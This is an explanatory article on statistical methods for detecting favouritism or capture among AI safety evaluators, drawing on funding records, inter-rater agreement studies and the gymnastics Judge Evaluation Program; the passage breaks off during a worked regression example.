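# Statistical detection of biased or captured evaluators in AI safety assessment

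## Who evaluates AI models and how their judgement can be compromised

Statistical detection of biased evaluators uses past verdicts to test whether those who judge the safety of AI models favour some of the companies that build them. An evaluator is any person, organisation or program whose judgement of a model serves as evidence about its safety. Many evaluators depend on the company whose model they assess, because it pays them, gives them access or may one day hire them. Most of the methods come from other fields. Statisticians and economists have used them on skating and gymnastics judges, sumo wrestlers, teachers, pollution auditors and credit-rating agencies, looking for patterns that honest behaviour would rarely produce.

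The models at issue are mostly "frontier" models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers usually publish a system card for each such model, a document that describes the model and reports its pre-release tests.

### Three kinds of evaluator

A third-party organisation is a body outside the developer that tests the developer's models or checks its safety claims. *Third-Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), the developers' own account of the practice, describes three roles for such an organisation. It may confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. It may apply its own methods. Or it may act more like a contractor than a checker, supplying expertise and working hours that the developer lacks.

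A red-teamer attacks a model or its safeguards to find failures before others do. For example, a biologist might try to get a model to give instructions for growing a pathogen, or a security firm might try to get past the filters. Some red-teamers are on the developer's staff, some are freelancers, and some work for third-party organisations, so this category overlaps with third-party evaluators.

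An automated grader, often called an LLM (large language model) judge, is an AI model that scores the outputs of AI models. Graders are useful because a large test produces more transcripts than people can read. A grader has no career to protect, but the people who choose it and write its instructions can influence its scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) lists choosing automated scorers and deciding what counts as harm among the powers of whoever sets an evaluation's rules. A grader may also prefer text from its own model family.

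An evaluation can produce a score, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completed, a red-teamer's list of failures, or a pass or fail against some threshold. It can also produce a written opinion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is unclear whether that counts as a pass. Such opinions carry more information than a score but are much harder to put into a dataset.

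### From a result to a release

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually start by measuring whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Results from outside evaluations can supplement the developer's internal process at both steps, but not replace it.

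Developers have also had considerable control over whether outsiders test their models at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% for third-party replication because OpenAI committed to working with outsiders only where it judged that a release needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Acting on a bad result at that stage may mean delaying the launch.

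Laws have begun to call for outside checks on AI developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and Illinois' SB 315, a state law that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Because developers hire the auditors, SB 315 creates a market for auditing but still gives developers a say in who audits them.

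### The main bodies in late 2026

METR is probably the best known of the nonprofits. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and brought six METR employees into its offices with company equipment, but kept the power to require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September.

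Other private bodies include Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI; the research institute Epoch AI; SecureBio, which covers biological risks; and Irregular, which covers cyber attacks. Conventional contractors also do this work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence firm Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients.

Governments have their own evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such institutes belong to an international network, NAAIMES, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (NAAIMES, 2026). These ten members do not provide ten independent measurements. Adan and colleagues coded who did what in the network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes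 leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model.

### Who pays for the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), the broadest count of who conducts and funds this work, covers all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards. Of these, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer tested its own model. The other 166 or so were external, roughly two per card. The same outside organisations recur across developers, and in some cases developers fund the organisations that help evaluate them.

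Tracing each evaluation to the organisation behind it, and each organisation to its funders, led to a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. To test this, an analyst estimates how concentrated funding would be if money were allocated to evaluators at random, then checks whether the actual concentration is higher. Concentration is not evidence that any verdict was distorted, but it means that several evaluators who agree may share a funder, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

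The second step is limited by what evaluators and funders disclose. Epoch AI's *Funders* page is relatively detailed. It gives donors, dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but lists only donations of $70,000 or more. Many organisations publish less, and when a funder is not named, its link to the evaluator is missing from the map and the evaluator looks independent of it.

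Evaluations that no developer chose to cite are also missing, and there are many of them, at least in some fields. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* drew on 248 third-party sources about matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, compared with 186 release reports by developers. Developers have a stake in what their system cards include, and Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they promote some findings over others through what they feature in the cards and which evaluators they give access to. It can also be unclear whose evaluation a result comes from. An outside group may write a test that the developer runs, and *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting one can blur.

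The map is also limited to funding. It was not designed to compare verdicts, so researchers can use it to decide where to look for favouritism but not to detect it.

### Channels of dependence

An evaluator and a developer form a connected pair if money, access, staff, ownership or a shared model family links them. Some of these links are easy to find from outside, but others leave almost no evidence.

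Fees are the most obvious way an evaluator's judgement can be compromised. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that frontier companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations, and compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. However, METR has said that it accepts no funding from frontier developers, and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that it had carried out no paid evaluations as of November 2026 and would disclose any that it did. Contracts for paid evaluations are normally private. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke agreements, rarely seen by the public, that can let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

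The prospect of repeat business can sway an evaluator without any agreement with the developer. A developer who dislikes a verdict can hire someone else for the next model, and every evaluator knows this. The only public evidence is which evaluators successive system cards name. If an evaluator's name disappears after a harsh report, the developer may have dropped it, but the evaluator may also have been busy.

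Model access can compromise judgement in the same way, even among evaluators who refuse fees. METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Adan and colleagues use similar reasoning when they code who controls an evaluation's resources. They treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for the funded period, but credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can withdraw them. Access is usually recorded in system cards and evaluators' reports, but refusals of access seldom become public.

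A developer that grants access can also gain control over what the evaluator publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and share its highest-level conclusions freely, so readers know those conclusions and know that they cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

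METR has criticised a developer's work despite depending on developers for access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing among other things a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. The review is evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever a developer puts forward. It is weaker evidence that access has no subtler influence on METR's judgement, because nobody knows what METR would have written with no access to lose.

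Grants and donations leave the best public record, but it needs careful reading. In 2025, Transluce received no revenue from AI developers themselves, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. A search for corporate donors would have missed this money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a longer chain, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold their shares, and replies that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions because the public has to be able to trust the result. That may well be right about legitimacy,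 but whether the chain changes evaluation scores is a separate question that data could in principle settle.

Investment announcements sometimes disclose equity stakes in evaluators, and a stake does not necessarily give the evaluator a reason to be lenient. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) raises the case of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a competitor of OpenAI owns part of OpenAI's assessor, and any incentive would be to assess OpenAI harshly. The announcements do not establish whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire.

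The prospect of a future job is the hardest source of influence for outsiders to detect. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which outsiders know only because METR disclosed it. The standard checklist, as Bak-Coleman points out, covers only simultaneous employment, so the recorded answer was "No". Completed moves between developers and evaluators later appear on personal websites and staff pages, but declined offers and hopes that never became offers leave no public record.

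Friendship and family can also tie evaluators to AI developers. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of them. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of a security incident at OpenAI is married to someone who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation; a spokesperson said the appointment came after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging frontier models. They have a point, but a small field also makes the effect of these ties hard to measure, because the measurement requires some evaluators without them and there may be hardly any.

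### Four explanations for one pattern

Suppose an evaluator keeps giving one developer's models better marks than other evaluators give them. Corruption is only one possible reason.

The evaluator may be incompetent. In most fields incompetence produces errors in both directions, but an unskilled red-teamer finds few failures, which makes a model look safe. Incompetence can therefore look like leniency, though it should benefit all developers, whether or not they are connected to the tester. The exception is when a developer seeks out weak testers. Its models will then look safer than they should, even if the testers are sincere.

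An evaluator may also honestly hold a different standard. For example, one person may think a model that refuses nine in ten dangerous requests is safe enough, while another may not. If the standard affects all developers' scores equally, it shows up as leniency, an evaluator's tendency to score everyone higher or lower than other evaluators do. But a standard that happens to suit one company can be mistaken for bias. An evaluator who values refusals above all else will rate the most cautious developer highly, even with no ties to it.

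Bias is a systematic error in one direction, whether or not anybody intends it. Unconscious bias can affect judgement most when the evidence is ambiguous, which is common. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had multiple plausible interpretations. Someone who likes and respects the people they work alongside may choose the more favourable interpretation every time without noticing.

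Capture is bias caused by the evaluator's dependence on the party it assesses. Its crudest form is bribery, where a reward is exchanged for a verdict, but capture can also be unconscious. A captured evaluator's scores should change with that dependence, becoming more favourable when a contract starts and less favourable when it ends, whereas the effects of incompetence and honest standards should stay the same. It can be unclear which results favour an AI developer. Leicht argues that developers have turned somewhat scary capability results to their own advantage, so an evaluator who wanted to please such a developer might exaggerate what its model can do.

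### The statistics of a suspicious score

Nobody observes the bribe, so one works out what the scores would look like with it and without it, and tests the difference.

A hypothetical evaluator rates safety from 0 to 100 and has published 32 reports, 16 on developers connected to it and 16 on unconnected ones. Each model also has an independent estimate of its true quality.

A *residual* is what remains of a score after subtracting the yardstick and the evaluator's usual leniency. If an evaluator gives a model 83, the yardstick is 70, and the evaluator usually scores models 4 points above the yardstick, the residual is 9.

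A single residual cannot prove favouritism, so one compares averages. Suppose scores average 4 points above the yardstick for developers with no connection to the evaluator, and 10 points above it for connected developers. The 6-point difference is an estimate of favouritism, the extra score in connected pairs that quality and leniency don't explain.

The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 16 scores has a standard error of 8/√16 = 2 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points.

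The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no favouritism. Here the gap of 6 is about 2.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.04. This does not mean there is a 4% chance that the evaluator is honest. An investigator who ran the same test on 25 honest evaluators should expect about one to have a p-value this low.

A *regression with an indicator variable* makes the same comparison by fitting an equation to all the reports at once:

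score − yardstick = leniency + β × connected + error

The indicator "connected" equals 1 for a connected pair and 0 otherwise, so β estimates the favouritism, which is 6 points in the example. Unlike comparing two averages, this method lets one add terms for the type of risk or the date of the test and check whether the 6-point difference remains.

A *fixed effect* is a separate constant for each member of a group, here for each evaluator. If one evaluator scores every developer 4 points high and another scores every developer 3 points low, their constants are +4 and −3, and neither habit is counted as favouritism. However, an evaluator who has only assessed connected developers provides no information about β, because the analyst cannot separate that evaluator's favouritism from ordinary leniency.

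Small records also lower a test's *statistical power*, which is the probability that it detects a bias of a given size when that bias exists. With the hypothetical evaluator's 32 reports and the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05, a test would miss a true favourable bias of 3 points about four times in five.

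## Assembling the record and choosing a yardstick for true quality

To run a regression like this, an auditor needs a table of past verdicts, a register of connections and a yardstick for true quality. AI evaluators rarely publish any of these in a usable form, so assembling the record may take longer than analysing it.

### What goes in the record

Each row of the table should hold one evaluator's judgement of one model on one test item, with the score, the date and the protocol. Most published results are averages over many items, which makes them hard to compare. If one evaluator finds that a model refused 92% of dangerous requests and another finds 85%, the second may be harsher or may have used harder requests. With item-level results, the auditor can compare the two on the requests they share. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing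 such results routinely and presents OpenEval, an archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 test items. An auditor of evaluators also needs different evaluators' scores for the same response.

The protocol column records how the evaluator ran the test. EvalEval, a coalition of evaluation researchers, asks for the decoding settings, reasoning budget (how much computation the model may use before it answers), output length, test software version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. How the evaluator reached the model also matters. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and found that filters outside the model accounted for silent non-answers in up to 78.6% of cases. An evaluator using the public interface might count these as safe outcomes, even though one with direct access to the model might get answers.

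IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared format, EveryEvalEver, with fields for who produced a result, which model they tested, the settings and how to interpret the score. Contributors may leave fields blank, which keeps useful data in the collection but can distort an audit. If connected evaluators omit the reasoning budget more often than others, an analyst who drops incomplete rows also drops a disproportionate share of the connected pairs.

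The auditor should complete the register of connections before examining any scores. Whether to count a small grant from a foundation whose donors own shares in a developer is a matter of judgement, and someone who already knows which evaluators were generous will be tempted to choose a definition of "connection" that includes them. Each entry needs a start and end date, because an evaluator's dependence can change between two reports. It also needs a size relative to the evaluator's income, because a $200,000 contract could be half the budget of a small nonprofit but trivial to a defence contractor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they assess.

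The record can start with evaluators' own declarations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists potential conflicts of interest among the minimum that evaluators should disclose. But an empty entry in the register can mean that the auditor looked for a connection and found none, or that nobody looked, so the register should record which.

### Why overlap matters more than volume

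A large table of scores can still be useless for detecting favouritism. Suppose one evaluator scores 10,000 answers from developer A's model, another scores 10,000 from developer B's, and A's model comes out 5 points ahead. A's model may be safer, or its evaluator may be lenient or biased. Scoring another 10,000 answers from each model would measure the gap more precisely, but we still couldn't tell what caused it.

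Now suppose that both evaluators score the same 200 answers, 100 from each model. The first evaluator scores B's answers 3 points higher than the second does, and A's answers 8 points higher. Quality cannot explain these differences, because the answers are the same. The 3 points look like leniency, and the additional 5 points look like the first evaluator's favouritism towards A or the second's hostility towards it.

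Not every evaluator has to judge every item. If the first and second evaluators share some items, and the second and third share others, the auditor can compare the first with the third through the second. This comparison is weak if either pair shares only a handful of items.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used a design with heavy overlap. They sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors. Annotators rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. In the second round, 12 annotators gave 34,848 ratings to 2,904 responses, an average of 12 ratings per response. The statistical model included a separate term for each annotator's severity, so that a harsh annotator did not make any one model look worse.

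Published evaluations of frontier models have far less overlap. The few external evaluations in a system card may each cover a different risk. An auditor will often have to create overlap by giving stored transcripts to new evaluators, as in a back-check.

### Five possible yardsticks

When two evaluators disagree, an analyst needs an estimate of true quality to tell which of them is wrong, because overlap alone is not enough. Every available estimate has weaknesses.

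The *panel median* is the middle score when the panel's scores are in order. One extreme score barely moves it, but the panel must be reasonably large. With only two evaluators, the median lies halfway between their scores, so both look equally wrong.

The *average of the other evaluators* keeps an evaluator's own score out of the yardstick. Suppose four honest evaluators give a model 70 and a fifth gives it 80. The average of all five is 72, which makes the fifth look only 8 points too generous, while the average of the other four shows the full 10. But the score of 80 is still part of everyone else's yardstick, so each honest evaluator is compared with 72.5 and appears 2.5 points too harsh. In this case, the median of all five, 70, gives the right error for every evaluator.

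In *expert re-grading*, specialists judge the same cases again, usually with more time and with recordings or transcripts. This makes sense when the original evaluators were rushed or unskilled. However, the specialists may have connections of their own, and their scores may drift towards the original ones if they can see them.

An *objective answer key* leaves little room for opinion. For example, evaluators can check whether a model broke into a target computer. But keys exist mainly for capabilities, which are only part of safety. Jin and colleagues measured what 12 models knew about hazardous topics, how well they withstood manipulation, and how usable their harmful answers were. Across models, these three measures had correlations of only 0.33 to 0.56. A key for hazardous knowledge is therefore a poor yardstick for verdicts on safeguards.

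Later outcomes can sometimes reveal whether a verdict was right, but serious incidents are rare, and a developer that fixes a flaw after a harsh report prevents the incident that would have confirmed the report. Outcomes can also be hard to define. *TastyBench*, a test of whether AI models can recognise good research, used how quickly papers gather citations as its outcome, but says this proxy is probably flawed. *rTaste* (2026) cites evidence that people's judgements of research ideas can change once someone carries them out. A yardstick based on outcomes may therefore penalise evaluators for missing what nobody could have known at the time.

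### The Judge Evaluation Program in gymnastics

The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) has monitored its judges with a statistical system, the Judge Evaluation Program, whose development began in 2006. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, rebuilt the statistics with data from 21 international and continental competitions held between 2013 and 2016. The data included 78,696 marks for 11,940 performances in artistic gymnastics alone. Typically, five ordinary judges and two "reference judges" mark the execution of each routine from 0 to 10.

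The program compares each mark with a control score, its measure of what the routine deserved. The FIG can produce control scores from video after a competition, but it did not have them for every performance and could not explain how it had set the existing ones. Mercier and Heiniger therefore used the median of all the marks they had for each routine.

Judging error turned out to shrink as performances improved. A near-perfect routine contains few faults, so judges have few chances to miss one. To allow for this, Mercier and Heiniger fitted a curve, σ(c), which gives the standard deviation of judging error at each control score c. A judge's *marking score* for one performance is

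m = (s − c) / σ(c)

where s is the judge's mark. For men's artistic gymnastics, Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, give the values of σ in the second column below. The third column shows what an error of 0.2 points amounts to at each level.

| Control score | σ | 0.2-point error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
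| 7.0 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 7.5 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 8.0 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| 8.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 9.0 | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| 9.5 | 0.09 | 2.22 |

An error of 0.2 is unremarkable for a routine worth 7.0, but it is twice as large relative to judges' typical error for a routine worth 9.0.

A judge's overall marking score is the root-mean-square of the individual ones:

M = √[(m₁² + m₂² + … + mₙ²) / n]

For example, a judge might mark a 7.0 routine 0.2 too high, an 8.0 routine 0.1 too low, a 9.0 routine 0.2 too high and a 9.5 routine exactly right. The marking scores would be 0.65, −0.42, 1.33 and 0, and M would be about 0.77. A perfect judge has an M of 0 and a typical one has an M of about 1. Some apparatus are harder to judge than others (pommel horse is harder than vault), so the program uses a separate curve for each. An M of 1 therefore means much the same on every apparatus.

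Squaring removes the sign, so M measures inaccuracy but not bias. To measure leniency, Heiniger and Mercier take the plain average of the marking scores, which for this judge is +0.39. They subtract this average before estimating national bias, the tendency to favour gymnasts from the judge's own country.

The program also uses M to flag marks for review. It flags any mark that differs from the control score by more than 2 × σ(c) × M, unless the difference is 0.1 or less. At a control score of 9.0, the threshold is 0.18 points for a precise judge with an M of 0.6 and 0.45 points for an erratic judge with an M of 1.5. This makes it hard for a precise judge to cheat unnoticed. An erratic judge has more room to cheat, but a high M is itself a reason not to appoint that judge to important events. About 5% of marks exceed the threshold, and Mercier and Heiniger stress that a flag alone is not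 evidence of cheating.

Reference judges were a poor yardstick. The FIG picked them by hand and gave their marks extra weight when those marks differed strongly from the panel's, on the assumption that ordinary judges were sometimes incompetent or biased. In artistic gymnastics, Mercier and Heiniger found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups (p = 0.18). In the other disciplines, reference judges were either indistinguishable from ordinary judges or worse. The outside panels the FIG used for quick feedback during competitions did no better. Even the video reviews varied. Each had between two and seven officials, some of whom might be friends of the judges under review and know the original marks. Mercier and Heiniger recommended adding reference judges to the panel as equals, since a larger panel gives a more reliable median.

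An auditor of AI evaluators should likewise test a senior expert's accuracy before using that expert as the yardstick. The auditor should also check the shape of the noise curve in each new field. *Judging the Judges* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018), a companion paper with the same main title, applied the method to eight sports. In every sport except dressage, judges agreed more about the best performances. Dressage judges disagreed more as performances approached perfection, probably because they had different ideas of what makes a performance excellent.

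### When most of the panel leans the same way

A panel's median score is reliable only if most of its members are. Heiniger and Mercier could use the median partly because the FIG had assured them that most panels contain a majority of good judges. Nobody can yet give that assurance about AI evaluators, many of whom depend on the same few developers.

Suppose that a model deserves 70 and five evaluators judge it. Two unconnected evaluators give it 69 and 71. Three connected ones each add 6 points to their honest scores and give it 75, 76 and 77. The median is 75, so the connected evaluators appear to be off by 0, 1 and 2 points, while the honest ones appear 6 and 4 points too harsh. An auditor who checked each evaluator against the median would clear the three captured evaluators and suspect the two honest ones.

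Comparing the groups still shows the 6-point gap even though the yardstick is wrong, because the connected evaluators average 76 and the unconnected ones 70. But this comparison requires some unconnected evaluators on the panel. If all five add 6 points, every residual is close to zero, and only a yardstick from outside the panel could reveal the favouritism.

A panel can also lean the same way without any capture, because its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families to classify the relation between pairs of sentences, and used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the yardstick. If the models had erred independently, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one item in 1,000. They were all wrong on 51. Kohli converts such overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

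n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, n_eff is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, with ten AI judges worth about 3.5 independent ones, and found that varying the model family or the style of prompt did not eliminate the shared errors.

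The same formula applies to human evaluators who have similar training or use the same test suites. But to estimate φ, the auditor must know when each evaluator was wrong, which again requires an outside yardstick for at least a sample of items.

### How noisy are judgements of AI safety?

An auditor needs more judgements when they are noisier. In the earlier example with 16 reports in each group, scores had a standard deviation of 8 points. If the standard deviation were 16 points, the auditor would need 64 reports in each group for the same precision.

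Researchers usually report noise as agreement between raters. *Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, annotators agreed on 78% of cases, but kappa was only 0.525, which implies that they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.71 for the safety of responses in Arabic.

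Agreement can be much higher when a detailed rubric leaves little to interpretation. For *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert and three AI judges graded how well AI agents responded to a break-in. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by at most one point on 98% of checkpoints. The AI judges differed from one another mainly in strictness and showed little preference for particular models. This is the easiest kind of record to audit, because a leniency term can account for differences in strictness.

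Agreement also depends on the question. Annotators for *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, agreed closely on which type of disability a prompt concerned (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.86). They agreed less on whether the prompt was harmful (0.63) and less still on how severe the harm was (0.43 to 0.56). When they judged whether a model's response was harmful, kappa averaged only 0.31. The raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically, yet their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Each rater also gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability, which an auditor might mistake for favouritism.

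Noise can vary with the model, much as it varies with the quality of a gymnastics routine. Ford and colleagues found that annotators gave exactly the same rating 79% of the time for GPT-4o but only 46% of the time for Pixtral 12B, which produced far more harmful answers. An auditor who assumed the same σ for both would flag too many ratings of Pixtral. Chance-corrected measures of agreement can mislead when ratings vary little. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses were harmless, so even small disagreements lowered alpha sharply. Its alpha was 0.28, while a measure designed for lopsided data gave 0.96.

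Human and automated scores may also need separate calibration. The three experts in Jin and colleagues' study agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 on defence against manipulation and 0.85 on harm (1 would mean that all differences in scores came from the answers and none from the raters). The automated grader gave scores 24 and 18 points higher than the experts on these measures, on a 100-point scale, but ranked answers in a broadly similar order. If an auditor used this grader as the yardstick, honest human experts would appear to score about 20 points too low.

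### How far experts agree

Even experienced people may barely agree on safety judgements that have no rubric or answer key. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals for AI safety research, with four researchers scoring each one. Two researchers' preferences between a pair of proposals initially matched only 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

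The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not raise agreement with researchers outside the pair. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence in the revised judgement. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, and estimated agreement at 77%.

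Transcripts of the discussions suggest that 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know of relevant earlier work. More often the disagreement was substantive, and more careful reading would not have resolved it. Different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, accounted for 23%, and different views of what makes a proposal valuable accounted for 21%.

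A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which the commenter thought too little to form a considered opinion. Each researcher did have just 150 minutes for 15 proposals, and agreement might well improve with more time. Safety evaluators usually study a model for longer than that, so 53% is probably too pessimistic for them.

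The filtering in *TASTE* is useful for building a benchmark but risky in an audit, because keeping only confident, clear-cut judgements discards the ambiguous cases, where bias is most likely to show. Discussion lets one evaluator's bias influence another's score, so the record should keep each evaluator's score from before any discussion as well as the final one.

An average of several experts is a better yardstick than any one of them, but it complicates comparisons between raters and experts. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI models, notes that a rater can agree with the average of two experts more than the experts agree with each other, because averaging removes some of the experts' individual noise. That rater is not necessarily more skilled than the experts.

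### Differences in method that look like bias

Two honest evaluators can test the same model on the same items and still get different results. On the *TASTE* benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the highest. Swapping the order of two proposals in the prompt also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, is especially troublesome because it often depends on the evaluator's connection to the developer, which is what the auditor is investigating. A developer may give a connected evaluator more computing credits and deeper access. That evaluator can then elicit more dangerous capabilities and report a worse safety result than an unconnected evaluator with a small budget. If the connected evaluator also interprets ambiguous evidence generously, the two effects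 may cancel out, and the auditor will find no favouritism.

The auditor can control for reasoning budget, access and number of attempts in the regression, or compare only results with matching protocols. Neither approach works if every connected evaluator has deep access and no unconnected one does, because the effect of the connection can't be separated from the effect of the access, however many rows the table has.

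Leaving the model version out of the record can cause similar errors. In Ford and colleagues' study, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 3.5 and about 19% to 20% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the record said only "Claude", an evaluator who tested the older version would seem far more generous to Anthropic than one who tested the newer. A change in the raters' severity could account for part of the rise, because 17 annotators rated the first generation and 12 rated the second.

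Common protocols would remove some of these differences. The international network of government institutes has completed its first guidance on best practice, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects it to make evaluations more comparable. The institutes have not yet agreed on which elicitation work evaluators should prioritise or how flexible a standard report template should be. Until they do, an auditor has to reconstruct each protocol from what the evaluator chose to publish.

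## Measuring favouritism towards a connected developer

An auditor can estimate favouritism by subtraction if several evaluators have scored the same models, there is a standard to compare their scores against, and their connections to developers are on record. In the invented example in the table below, evaluator A receives funding from the developer of model X but has no link to the developers of Y and Z. Three other evaluators, with no link to any of the developers, scored the same models for safety from 0 to 100.

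| Model | Evaluator A | Average of the other three | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (connected to A) | 82 | 73 | 9 |
| Y | 64 | 61 | 3 |
| Z | 71 | 68 | 3 |

A has no known reason to favour Y or Z, yet scores both 3 points higher than the other evaluators do, so A's leniency is 3 points. If A were equally lenient towards X, it would give X 73 + 3 = 76. A gave X 82, so the favouritism estimate is 6 points.

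The leniency figure should come from the unconnected models alone. The average of all three gaps is 5, and subtracting 5 from X's gap would leave only 4 points of favouritism, because some of the favouritism would have been counted as leniency. Heiniger and Mercier averaged over all of a judge's marks, but this hardly affected their results because only about 2% of the marks in men's artistic gymnastics went to the judge's compatriots. The effect could be larger for an AI evaluator, which may have a connection to a third of the developers it assesses.

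The same table would result if A were naturally 9 points lenient and took 6 points off its funder's rivals. In both cases, X gains 6 points on its rivals. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor needs A's scores for models that neither compete with X nor have a connection to A. Such models are scarce because most frontier developers compete with one another.

With a single score for X, the 6 points could also be chance, so a real audit needs many items from each developer.

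### The estimate as a regression

With many items, the auditor can fit one equation to all the scores:

score = leniency of evaluator + quality of item + β × connected + error

As before, each evaluator has a constant for leniency and β measures favouritism. In place of the yardstick, each item now has a constant for its quality, which the regression estimates from all the evaluators' scores.

Applied to the invented table, the equation gives

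β = (82 − 67.5) − (73 − 64.5) = 14.5 − 8.5 = 6

where 67.5 is A's average score for Y and Z, and 64.5 is the other evaluators' average for them. A puts X 14.5 points ahead of its rivals, while the others put it only 8.5 points ahead. Economists call this a difference in differences.

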